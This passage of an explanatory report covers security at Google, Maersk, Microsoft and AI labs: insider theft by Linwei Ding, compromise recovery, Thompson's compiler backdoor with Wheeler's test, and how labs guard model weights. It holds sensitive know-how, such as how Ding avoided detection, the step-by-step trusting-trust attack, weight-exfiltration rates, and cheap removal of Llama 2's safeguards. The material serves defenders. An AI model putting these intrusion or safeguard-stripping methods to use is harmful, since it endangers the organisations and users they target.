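- Google imports open-source code, and it often lacks the same review controls over every change that outside developers make.
- In an emergency, an engineer can override the check after giving a written reason. The system records a snapshot of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service.
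- Services that handle no sensitive data may have looser policies, and some turn Binary Authorization off entirely. Other services can get exceptions in rare cases.
- Google says human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, for which it uses "alternative controls" that it does not describe.

The last exception matters to AI labs because their researchers constantly run new experimental code, and some of it has to read the model weights.

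A certificate also shows only where a program came from. If the 2009 intruders had hidden a few lines in Google's repository, the build system would later have compiled them and issued a valid certificate for the result. Once a company introduces Binary Authorization, adding malicious code becomes much harder, but the company still has to inspect the code it already has.

Google introduced Binary Authorization much as it moved employees to BeyondCorp. Teams first ran it in a mode that recorded violations without blocking them, fixed the problems, and then switched on enforcement. Lees and Chuvakin report that while Google only monitored, its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually start with enforcement after a brief trial of the rules, while existing ones still need cleaning up. That fits Microsoft's view that building a secure environment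 is easier than securing an old one.

### What Google says about security keys

Google has explained in detail how these mechanisms work but has published little about how many attacks they stopped. Its best-known result concerns employee logins. On 23 July 2018, the journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Google: Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since early 2017, when the company began requiring physical security keys. A spokesperson told him there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then.

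The claim is believable because a security key signs a message that includes the address of the website the browser is visiting. If an employee logs in to a convincing copy of Google's sign-on page, the signature is for the wrong address and the thief can't use it. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because the employee can type it into the fake page and the thief can immediately enter it on the real one.

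But the spokesperson's wording covers only takeovers that somebody noticed. The evidence comes from the company, and no outsider appears to have measured the result. The keys also don't protect against malware on an employee's laptop.

Google does not appear to have announced another intrusion like Aurora, but it may have had one that it never detected or chose not to disclose. Its 2010 announcement of Aurora did not mention the surveillance database that US officials described in 2013.

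### The engineer who copied Google's AI secrets

When Google published its first paper on Binary Authorization for Borg in December 2019, it defined insider risk to include both employees who abuse their access and attackers who steal an employee's credentials (Google, 2019). *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a book by Google staff on secure and reliable systems, adds that the design defences are the same in both cases. The best-documented test of Google's defences against an insider is the case of Linwei Ding.

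Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains AI models, so he was allowed to read confidential material about those data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted the contents of internal documents into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the uploads no longer looked like Google's files.

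The trade secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The list does not include model weights. The indictment cited more than 1,000 files, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later figure of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. That averages fewer than four documents a day over the period in the indictment.

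Google had many controls that might have caught Ding, but none revealed his uploads while they were happening. The Department of Justice lists device authentication, two-factor login, logs of file transfers, and a system that monitored the network for sensitive data leaving it. Google also compared employees' network addresses with their use of door badges and automatically limited network access for people travelling to China.

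On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work. On 8 December he signed an affidavit that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before leaving Google, so he must have done it after signing the affidavit.

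Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of his own AI start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was more than 19 months old. Surveillance footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while he was in China.

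A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that a rational jury could not have concluded that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that taking them would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

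#### What zero trust could have done about it

BeyondCorp's checks did not stop Ding because he was an employee in good standing, with a managed laptop, both sign-on factors and a job that required confidential documents. His uploads went to the internet, which BeyondCorp lets laptops reach freely. Binary Authorization did not apply either, because it stops one person from changing production software alone, not from reading documents alone.

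Under zero trust, companies should also give people only the access their work requires, and the two sides disagreed about how well Google had done this. The indictment says Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. They wanted to show that Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep the documents secret. The jury evidently disagreed, but its verdict does not settle how many people had access. If the figure is even roughly right, Google carefully controlled who could enter its systems but let a very large number of those people open many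 of these documents.

Narrower access would have protected most of those documents from most employees. It would have helped less against Ding, whose work gave him good reasons to read about the data centres. To catch someone like him, a company depends on noticing unusual behaviour, such as an engineer copying documents about many components into a notes application. Once investigators knew whom to look at, they could reconstruct a year of uploads from Google's logs. They appear to have looked that far back only after the news from Beijing, three weeks after he had admitted to the December uploads.

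This is worrying because of the equivalence Joyner and colleagues draw between insiders and outsiders. An intruder who controlled the laptop of an engineer like Ding could have read the same documents, and a state intelligence service would probably copy them more discreetly than Ding did. But the intruder would still have to get malware onto the laptop and keep it hidden, which gives the defender chances to detect him that Google did not have with Ding.

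### Data in a supplier's hands

In June 2025 intruders got into a Google database hosted by Salesforce, which stores sales and client records for other companies. Google disclosed this on 5 August in an update to *The Cost of a Call*, an article by its threat researchers about the group responsible. The database held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Google said the intruders retrieved data for a short time before it cut off their access, and that they obtained only basic, largely public business information.

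The article, which Google had first published in June to warn others, describes the group's usual method. A caller pretends to be from the IT department and persuades an employee to approve a new application for the company's Salesforce account. The attackers control the application, which is a modified version of a genuine data-export tool. Google said the activity in its own case was similar but did not explain exactly what happened.

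If the usual method worked, the employee would have logged in properly and then authorised the application used for the theft, so the intruders did not need to steal a password or defeat a security key. The application could then have requested data directly from Salesforce, without going through Google's access proxy or running on a device in Google's inventory. Salesforce's rules would have determined who could approve an application and how much it could export.

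The loss seems to have been minor, and it isn't evidence about the security of Google's internal applications. But suppliers may also hold a company's most sensitive data, and BeyondCorp protects the data they hold only if the company can make them enforce equivalent checks, including checks on other programs.

### Why Google still wants a perimeter

"The hardened perimeter still has value," Heather Adkins said in an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast recorded on 11 November 2025. Adkins, who leads Google's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience and has worked at the company since 2002, also warned against a "bonbon" that is hard only on the outside. Google's public statements have sometimes made the perimeter sound obsolete. Walker's *In Madrid, a pitch for “open security”* (2022) dismissed the old "perimeter defense" model, which it described as high outside walls with no defences inside.

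The two positions are compatible, since Walker objected to perimeters with no further defences behind them. Google had also kept a network perimeter all along. Requests from the internet enter its production systems through a layer of front-end servers, and Google Cloud calls such protection a best practice against unauthorised traffic and floods of requests meant to overwhelm a service.

Adkins was talking about attackers who use AI to automate a whole intrusion, from researching a company to stealing its data. She expected such tools to waste a lot of time on approaches that fail, as human intruders do, so each additional barrier would slow them down. She compared these barriers to a castle's moat, several thick walls and keep. She also suggested looking for the parts of a network, such as access management, that make everything else harder to attack once they are hardened.

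## Rebuilding after a compromise: Google's guidance, Maersk and Microsoft

Google has not published how it removed the Aurora intruders, but its engineers have published general advice on recovering from such an attack. The fullest advice is in *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter of the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues including Heather Adkins. The chapter mentions changes Google made "overnight" after the attack, without identifying them, and lists BeyondCorp among the slower ones. Walker also connected BeyondCorp to the attack in his speech two years later.

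### Recovering while the attacker watches

When a service breaks, engineers usually repair it before working out the cause. In the same book's chapter on crisis management, Google reverses that order for a suspected break-in, because the attacker can respond to the repair. Perry and colleagues give the example of a company that finds an attacker on six machines but can't tell how he got in. The company takes all six offline to rebuild them, but the attacker is also on a seventh. He sees the six disappear and destroys whatever he can still reach.

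The attacker may also have read the plan, since attackers can read a company's email, calendars, bug reports and chats. Perry and colleagues therefore suggest that responders set up a new messaging system on new machines, such as inexpensive Chromebooks. They can use paper notecards until they are sure nobody on the team has a compromised computer. Google Cloud separately recommends preparing such a channel before an attack and keeping it unconnected to the company's normal sign-on system.

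A company that wants to keep its investigation secret can't do much of what it would do first in alarm. Google lists several common mistakes, including changing the affected users' passwords before the investigation is complete, taking systems offline before knowing how far the attack extends, and logging in to a compromised server, where the attacker can steal the investigator's credentials. Even suddenly tightening Windows security settings can reveal that the company has noticed something. An attacker who wants to stay may then go quiet, and investigators may miss some of his footholds. This is a problem for hardening a network in place, because most hardening changes something that an intruder with administrator rights can see.

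Waiting is also risky, because the attacker still has access. Perry and colleagues accept that a company may have to act early if the attacker is already taking sensitive data or destroying systems, though they compare doing so to entering "a game of chess". This exception could easily apply to an AI lab, since an intruder needs to copy the model weights only once.

### What to rebuild first

A company has to repair a system before it can safely repair anything that depends on it. Suppose an attacker has compromised several laptops and the configuration server that sets them up. If the company reinstalls the laptops first, the server may give them the attacker's settings again. Perry and colleagues suggest creating an isolated network, installing a fresh operating system on the server there, and configuring it by hand. The company can then use the server to set up clean laptops. Likewise,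 if the attacker has altered the tool that restores backups, the company has to fix the tool before restoring any data. In the worst cases, they write, the company may have to replicate its entire infrastructure, or at least the key parts.

Google's guidance usually favors reinstalling an infected machine over deleting the malware, because the attacker may have left several kinds of malware and the company may have found only one. But reinstalling helps only if the replacement software is clean. Many companies install machines from a "golden image", a snapshot of a whole system, which may contain the flaw the attacker used. Backups may also contain the attacker's changes, and a company that can't tell when those changes were made may need to rebuild large parts of its infrastructure "in parallel from scratch".

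On this advice, whether to clean up or rebuild depends heavily on how well a company can date the intrusion. Google discovered the theft of Gaia's code within weeks, so it may have had a reasonable case for cleaning up in place. The case was much weaker for the Silicon Valley company whose investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years.

A company that cannot immediately replace a compromised system, such as a database that would take weeks to rebuild, can isolate it on a separate network and restrict its traffic. Perry and colleagues call this a "pernicious form of technical debt", because an arrangement meant to last two weeks can last six months, and a new employee may reconnect the machine without knowing its history. They suggest putting highly visible stickers on such equipment.

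### An example with stolen keys and altered code

The hardest example in the chapter is a company whose attacker has had access for more than a month. He has stolen the secret keys that protect customers' connections to its website, and he is reading the executives' email. He has also put a back door in the source code to take two cents from every transaction. The investigators don't know how he got in or how he keeps his access, and he can monitor their work.

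Perry and colleagues suggest separate teams for email, source code, keys, customer data and the stolen money. They give no timetable, but the teams' needs suggest an order:

1. The responders move to equipment the attacker can't see, so that he cannot read about the later steps.
2. The source code team finds out when he changed the code and whether a safe earlier version exists. It also checks that he has not altered the repository's history, because it will rely on that history to identify the safe version.
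3. The company cuts off his access to email and source code at about the same time, since losing either would warn him. For email, it can turn the system off, lock every account or start a new system alongside the old one.
4. The source code team puts the cleaned program into service.
5. The keys team finds out how he reached the old keys, closes that route and installs new ones. If it installed them earlier, he could steal them again.
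6. The remaining teams reset customers' passwords where necessary and correct the accounts.

The third step is the riskiest. All the options for email are likely to alert the attacker, and none necessarily closes the route he used to get in. If he returns after learning what the company knows, he can choose a foothold it has not found.

### Maersk's rebuild in 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya shut down most of the operations of the Danish shipping company A.P. Moller-Maersk, according to Deloitte, which helped with the recovery. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, said it was designed to destroy a company's ability to process data. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, he said it arrived in an automatic update to MeDoc, a program for submitting Ukrainian tax returns. A domain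 administrator had logged on to Maersk's MeDoc server the day before. NotPetya stole his credential by capturing a password hash, the technique Stamos had described in 2010, and infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the best-known account of the recovery at Davos in January 2018. He said the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in "a heroic effort over ten days", according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. CIO Dive adds that he would normally have expected such work to take at least six months.

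Banks's figures confirm the scale but not the speed. He told Computer Weekly's audience of 49,000 destroyed laptops and about 3,500 destroyed servers out of 6,200. He counted only 1,200 applications, so he and Snabe must have defined them differently. His timeline, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, is slower:

- By the ninth day, Maersk had rebuilt its Active Directory and 2,000 laptops.
- After two weeks, it had restored all its global applications.
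- After four weeks, it had rebuilt all its laptops.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks says the business took three months to come fully back online. The "ten days" therefore probably refers to restoring the core systems. By the ninth day, Maersk had replaced only about 4 percent of the laptops it had lost.

Estimates of the cost also differ. Maersk put it at $200 million to $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). In 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

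Maersk restored its Active Directory largely by luck. "We had no copies of our Active Directory," its security chief, Powell, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO says NotPeyta devastated several unnamed US firms*. This was because NotPetya had also destroyed online backups. But a 48-hour power cut had taken a directory server in Lagos offline before the malware could reach it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect it. Banks thinks this saved as much as four weeks.

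Banks also had to choose between cleaning and rebuilding the damaged PCs. Microsoft had found a way to decrypt them, but somebody would have had to treat each one separately. He chose to install a new Windows build instead, which he thinks saved eight to ten days. Maersk still based the new network on its old directory, and it could restore data from backups because NotPetya had not infected its mainframes, Linux machines or storage network.

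### Why a destructive attack is easier to recover from

Maersk could see which machines it had lost. In its Copenhagen office, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked. A spy would have left them all working, so Maersk would have had to find the ones the spy controlled.

Maersk also knew when the damage had happened. The Lagos copy of the directory was useful because its server had been off during the attack. If a spy had added an account to the directory six months earlier, the Lagos copy would have included that account, and the spy could have used it to get into the rebuilt network.

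NotPetya spread automatically, and nobody seems to have been watching Maersk's response, so the company could recover in the open. Its staff improvised with WhatsApp and Twitter, and Banks says being frank about the attack helped him bring in outside engineers. A company that follows Google's advice for dealing with a spy has to keep its plans within a small group, at least at first.

The decision to rebuild was also easier for Maersk, because most of its operations had already stopped and rebuilding was the way to restart them. A company that suspects a spy still has working systems, so its executives have to interrupt operations to remove an intruder who may not be there. Afterward, they can't tell whether the intruder is gone just by checking that the laptops work.

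According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*, Maersk's chief executive said there had been "no data breach or data loss". A company that has been spied on, by contrast, has to assume that the spy knows every password and document he could have read. Its one advantage is that it has time to build new systems alongside the old ones, as Google did with its office network. Maersk had to recover quickly because it had ships waiting to unload.

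### Microsoft's clean directory for administrators

A company can't rely on a power cut to save its directory, so it has to protect the directory in advance. In *Total Identity Compromise* (2023), matthewzorich, a Microsoft employee, wrote that almost all the organisations Microsoft's incident responders help have an Active Directory, and that in most of these cases attackers had taken full control of it.

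Microsoft used to recommend protecting Active Directory with an Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), or "red forest", a small, separate forest for the accounts and workstations of the people who administered the main one. The main forest trusted the red forest, but not vice versa. A company moves its most important users and data to a pristine forest, whereas it moved only its administrators to a red forest and left the everyday systems where they were.

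The design follows what Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* calls the clean-source principle, which is that everything a system's security depends on must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. The reason, according to the security firm ERNW's *Active Directory Security Best Practices*, is that if A controls B and B controls C, then A indirectly controls C. In the invented company described earlier, the intruders used two administrators' credentials to get from the saleswoman's laptop to the directory. With a red forest, the directory's administrators would have worked only from dedicated machines, so their credentials should not have been on the file server.

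A red forest did not remove an existing compromise from the forest it managed. An account that intruders had already added to the main directory kept its privileges until somebody noticed it.

Microsoft now treats ESAE as suitable only for exceptional cases. Mar-Elia, of the directory-security company Semperis, dates the replacement strategy to December 2020 (Mar-Elia calls it an evolution of the older approach). Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* gives several reasons for the change:

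- ESAE dates from a time when companies ran their directories on their own premises. It protected the administrators of those directories, but not the administrators of cloud accounts or other sensitive users.
- It made a company's systems more complicated and cost a lot to run.
- Companies can deploy cloud-based protection faster, for more people, and with less capital.

The last reason deserves some suspicion because Microsoft sells the cloud services it recommends. The first reason is sound, because intruders who can administer a company's cloud accounts may not need its old directory. Microsoft's reasons do not include any failure of red forests to protect the accounts inside them.

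Microsoft still runs a similar architecture itself, citing the "extreme security requirements" of its cloud services. It also accepts ESAE for isolated environments that can't use the cloud. An AI lab protecting its model weights from state intelligence services has needs closer to Microsoft's than to an ordinary customer's, so Microsoft's own practice may be the better guide.

### What Microsoft changed in place after 2023

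Intruders linked to two states still got into Microsoft's systems. In July 2023 the company disclosed that a group based in China had used a stolen signing key to forge sign-on tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. In January 2024 it disclosed that a Russian group had guessed the password of an old test account that had no two-factor login. The group then read senior executives' email and later reached some source code.

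The Chinese group had in effect taken over part of the control plane. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. That uncertainty favours rebuilding, by the reasoning in Google's guidance. But Microsoft could hardly turn off a cloud that other companies depend on, and it chose to harden its existing systems.

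It announced this programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By April 2025 it had spent the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the results as of July 2026:

- Phishing-resistant login covers 99.97 percent of combinations of user and device.
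- Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications.
- It has ended public access to more than 732,000 resources.
- "Cross-boundary credential isolation", which presumably means that credentials from one environment do not work in another, has reached 98.7 percent.
- Default settings stop 83 percent of its software pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources.

Several of these address the weaknesses behind the Russian intrusion. The attackers started with a weakly protected test account, used an old test application with excessive permissions, and crossed into the corporate environment. Microsoft had warned in an article on its own administrators' accounts that using one identity everywhere can give an attacker access to every environment.

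Cleaning up after years of growth takes a long time, even for Microsoft. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives in the initiative. More than a year later, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three that had reached their target, three that were nearly complete and twelve that had made significant progress. If there are still 28, the other ten had less progress to report. In a fresh environment, Microsoft would not have had to find 1.4 million unused applications, because nobody would have had a reason to move them there.

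The figures come from Microsoft and measure how widely it has applied its controls, not whether intruders remain. High percentages can also leave enough gaps for an attack. If Microsoft had half a million combinations of user and device, 0.03 percent would be 150 of them, and the Russian group needed only one account. The percentages also can't include accounts missing from the inventory, a particular danger with old test systems.

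### What a new environment has to import

A new environment starts without the old one's intruders, but it is useless until the owner brings in software, data and people, any of which can carry the compromise across. ERNW lists hardware, installation media, configuration and daily operations as the most common ways one system comes to control another, but a company leaving a suspect network faces additional ones.

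| Import | How it could carry the compromise | How to check or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's source code | Intruders added a back door through a developer's account | Compare it with a copy from before the intrusion, and have independent reviewers read the changes since |
| Outside software and installation media | Intruders altered the company's copy | Obtain it again from the supplier on a clean machine, and compare checksums |
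| Programs the company compiled | The build system inserted malicious code | Discard them, and compile the checked source code with clean tools |
| Documents and databases | A file exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, or intruders changed the records | Convert files to simpler formats on an isolated machine, and compare records with older backups |
| Model weights | The file runs code when a program loads it, or intruders changed the numbers | Use a format that can hold only numbers, and compare checksums recorded when training ended |
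| User accounts and permissions | Intruders invented a user or added privileges | Create new accounts from personnel records, with only the access each job needs |
| Passwords and keys | Intruders have copies | Replace all of them, since no test can show that nobody copied a key |
| Configuration | One permissive rule lets the intruders back in | Write the rules again, and have a second person review them |
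| Computers and other hardware | Malware survives in the firmware | Buy new equipment where possible, and verify its firmware before use |
| Employees | A dishonest employee, or an honest one with an infected file, brings something across | Require a second person to approve each import, and keep a record of it |

Most of these checks compare the suspect item with something the intruders could not have changed, such as a supplier's copy or an old backup. If no trustworthy copy exists, someone has to read the code line by line and may miss a well-disguised back door.

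New passwords can also be weaker than they look. Many directories store old password hashes to stop people from reusing passwords. If intruders have cracked a user's old hashes and found "password2019" followed by "password2020", they can guess the next one.

Compiled programs are a harder problem because the tools that produce them may be compromised. Perry and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds malicious code to glibc, a standard library, on a company's build system. Programs built with that library could contain the malicious code even if the company's own source code is clean. The company has to identify every program it built during the period at risk and find out where each one went. In 2020 intruders at the software company SolarWinds did something similar. When a build started, their malware briefly replaced one source file with a version containing a back door.

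### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The obvious remedy is to compile everything again from source code that somebody has checked. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could defeat it. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, is itself a program, and engineers normally use the existing version to compile the next one. The attack uses that habit:

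1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code. When the compiler recognises the program that handles logins, it now adds a back door that accepts a password he knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could find this change.
2. He adds a further change. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it now inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
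4. He deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But an engineer who compiles the clean compiler source has to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code.

If a company brings such a compiler into a fresh environment, the compiler will add the back door to the new login program. Google's Binary Authorization might not catch this either, because the program's certificate would correctly list clean source files.

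David A. Wheeler published a partial answer in 2005 and developed it in a doctoral dissertation in 2009. His test, diverse double-compiling, requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from an independent source:

1. The owner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies. Its bytes will usually differ from the suspect's, because a different compiler produced it.
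2. The owner uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. The owner compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The owner has a suspect compiler C, its source code s and a second compiler T. T(s) is the program that T produces from s. If C is clean, it should reproduce itself when it compiles s, so C(s) = C. T(s) is built from the same source code, so it should translate s in the same way as C does. The owner therefore checks whether (T(s))(s) = C. If C contains Thompson's attack, the two programs differ, because the attack is not in s and T did not add it.

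Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the test on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small Lisp compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted. The test exposed the corruption. The second compiler used in the test may be slow and have other faults, as long as it correctly compiles the source code of the compiler being tested and doesn't contain a matching attack. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance. The owner can make that harder by choosing an obscure second compiler or repeating the test with several.

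The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Even a time stamp can cause a harmless mismatch that somebody has to investigate. A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but a person still has to check that code for back doors. The owner also has to trust the computer that runs the test and check the other tools that could alter a program during a build. The test usually can't be used on firmware, because manufacturers rarely publish the source code.

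## How AI labs have secured the networks they already have

AI labs have so far mostly hardened their existing networks. They have also built some separate research environments, but they don't describe checking everything that enters them, which Microsoft's rules for a pristine forest require.

### What a lab has to protect

A lab's most obvious secret is its model weights. A thief who copies them has a working product as soon as he loads them onto suitable computers, whereas stolen source code such as Gaia's helps intruders only if they find a flaw in it.

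Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safety training. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that his research group had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safeguards from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022.

Training methods are harder to guard because they may not be in any file. Researchers interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, generally believed that some individual ideas could each make training ten times more efficient. One expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important methods, though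 probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

The training code and data are also worth stealing, and an intruder who altered either could sabotage a model without copying anything.

Google could in principle have locked away Gaia's source code in 2009, because the running service did not need it. A lab can't do that with model weights, because every computer that runs the model for customers has to load them. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* says the weights are vulnerable because they have to be online. Researchers also need quick access to the weights, and their experiments change constantly. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions to the security rules, with other controls to compensate. Google also ran its own data centres, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic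 rent much of their computing from other companies.

### Intrusions that have become public

The best-known intrusion at an AI lab happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion. It did not tell the public or the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

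OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it does not appear to have published its evidence. The loss may also have been more serious than the word "forum" suggests, since employees' discussions are likely to include training methods.

According to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*, three security researchers from the start-up Hacktron AI found another way into OpenAI in 2026, by exploiting a flaw involving Discourse, the forum software OpenAI used for communication. Employees could use Discourse to sign in to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the researchers got into several accounts. Users can connect such accounts to Slack, email and the code-hosting service GitHub, so a real attacker might have reached much more. The researchers stopped once they had demonstrated the problem, and OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it had fixed the flaws.

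The researchers first used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which struggled to find a way in. They switched to Opus 5 the day Anthropic released it, and it produced a working attack in about three hours.

Attackers have also gone after the labs' staff and suppliers. Harris and Harris mention a Chinese hacking group that sent targeted phishing messages to OpenAI employees. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a hacking group with no state backing, broke into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 by deceiving people. The group took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. It also hacked Microsoft and Okta, which provides sign-on services to other companies. Linwei Ding stole from Google while he was an employee there, but the theft did not involve model weights.

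None of these cases shows that a state has kept a lasting foothold in an AI lab. But the public record doesn't reliably show how often states succeed. Ladish compared leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency with published reports of intrusions, and found that most of the targets had never been publicly reported. OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for more than a year.

### Claims from unnamed insiders

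Harris and Harris go much further than the documented cases. They write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, and probably by other powers too. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of whom they don't name. Their main claims are:

- Lab insiders told them, during an investigation between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.
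- A former senior intelligence official said that China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. He said these cases were not public.
- A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs severely.
- A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said that both went unaddressed for months.

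In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, for TIME, Perrigo writes that officials and data-centre operators told Harris and Harris about an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. Perrigo names neither the company nor the attacker.

The researcher's account is the most useful of these because he could have seen the flaws himself and he described what each one allowed. His account is not evidence that anybody exploited them. Harris and Harris argue that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too, which is a reasonable worry but a guess.

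The claim about stolen weights would settle the question if true, but the published text leaves out which models were stolen, from which labs and when, and how the insiders knew. One of them told Harris and Harris about a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because "probably" everything was being spied on. Another former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that China had probably got in, but added that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research, but called this his own assumption.

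The former officials may know about classified cases. If so, their judgement deserves some weight, but outsiders can't tell how much of it rests on evidence and how much on their general experience of Chinese espionage.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it was unclear what the former researcher's claims referred to, that the claims "appear outdated", and that a committee of its board oversees its security programme. In this reply, OpenAI did not deny that the flaws existed.

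A lab would be sensible to plan as if a capable state had breached its network at some point, because its secrets are valuable and its defences were recently weak. But the public evidence is not strong enough to say that every lab has almost certainly been breached.

### The designs of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI outlined its security design in June 2024. It had created a series of research environments for developing its most advanced models, using computers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In OpenAI's description, a researcher who wants to study an unreleased model's weights would go through roughly these steps:

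1. She connects over a VPN and signs in through Microsoft's identity service, which looks for unusual logins.
2. She asks for access to the storage that holds the weights, using a tool called AccessManager. More than one person has to approve the request. An AI model suggests the narrowest suitable role, so that she doesn't ask for a broader one than she needs.
3. Her access expires after a set time unless she renews it.
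4. Her experiment runs in a container, and the network lets it contact only a short list of approved internet addresses.

An intruder who controlled an employee's laptop could presumably do whatever the employee could until her access expired. The intruder would still have to get the model weights out through an approved address or back through the laptop. OpenAI says it has other ways to detect theft but keeps them secret.

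These environments are a separate network for OpenAI's most valuable work, but they are not a fresh environment, because OpenAI connected the identity service to its existing systems for deciding what employees may do. Intruders who already controlled those systems might be able to approve their own requests. OpenAI hired an outside company to attack the environment as a test, but it does not describe checking for earlier tampering in the code and data it brought in.

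In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people have to authorise access to model weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. Anthropic was adding these controls to systems it already used, so this was mainly hardening in place.

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, because files that large take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. An intruder could copy it in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the lab limited outbound traffic to ten megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days, giving the lab that long to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary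 and expected eventually to set them so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected.

This limit doesn't protect training methods. An intruder could send a page of notes explaining one in a fraction of a second, and the traffic would look like any other message.

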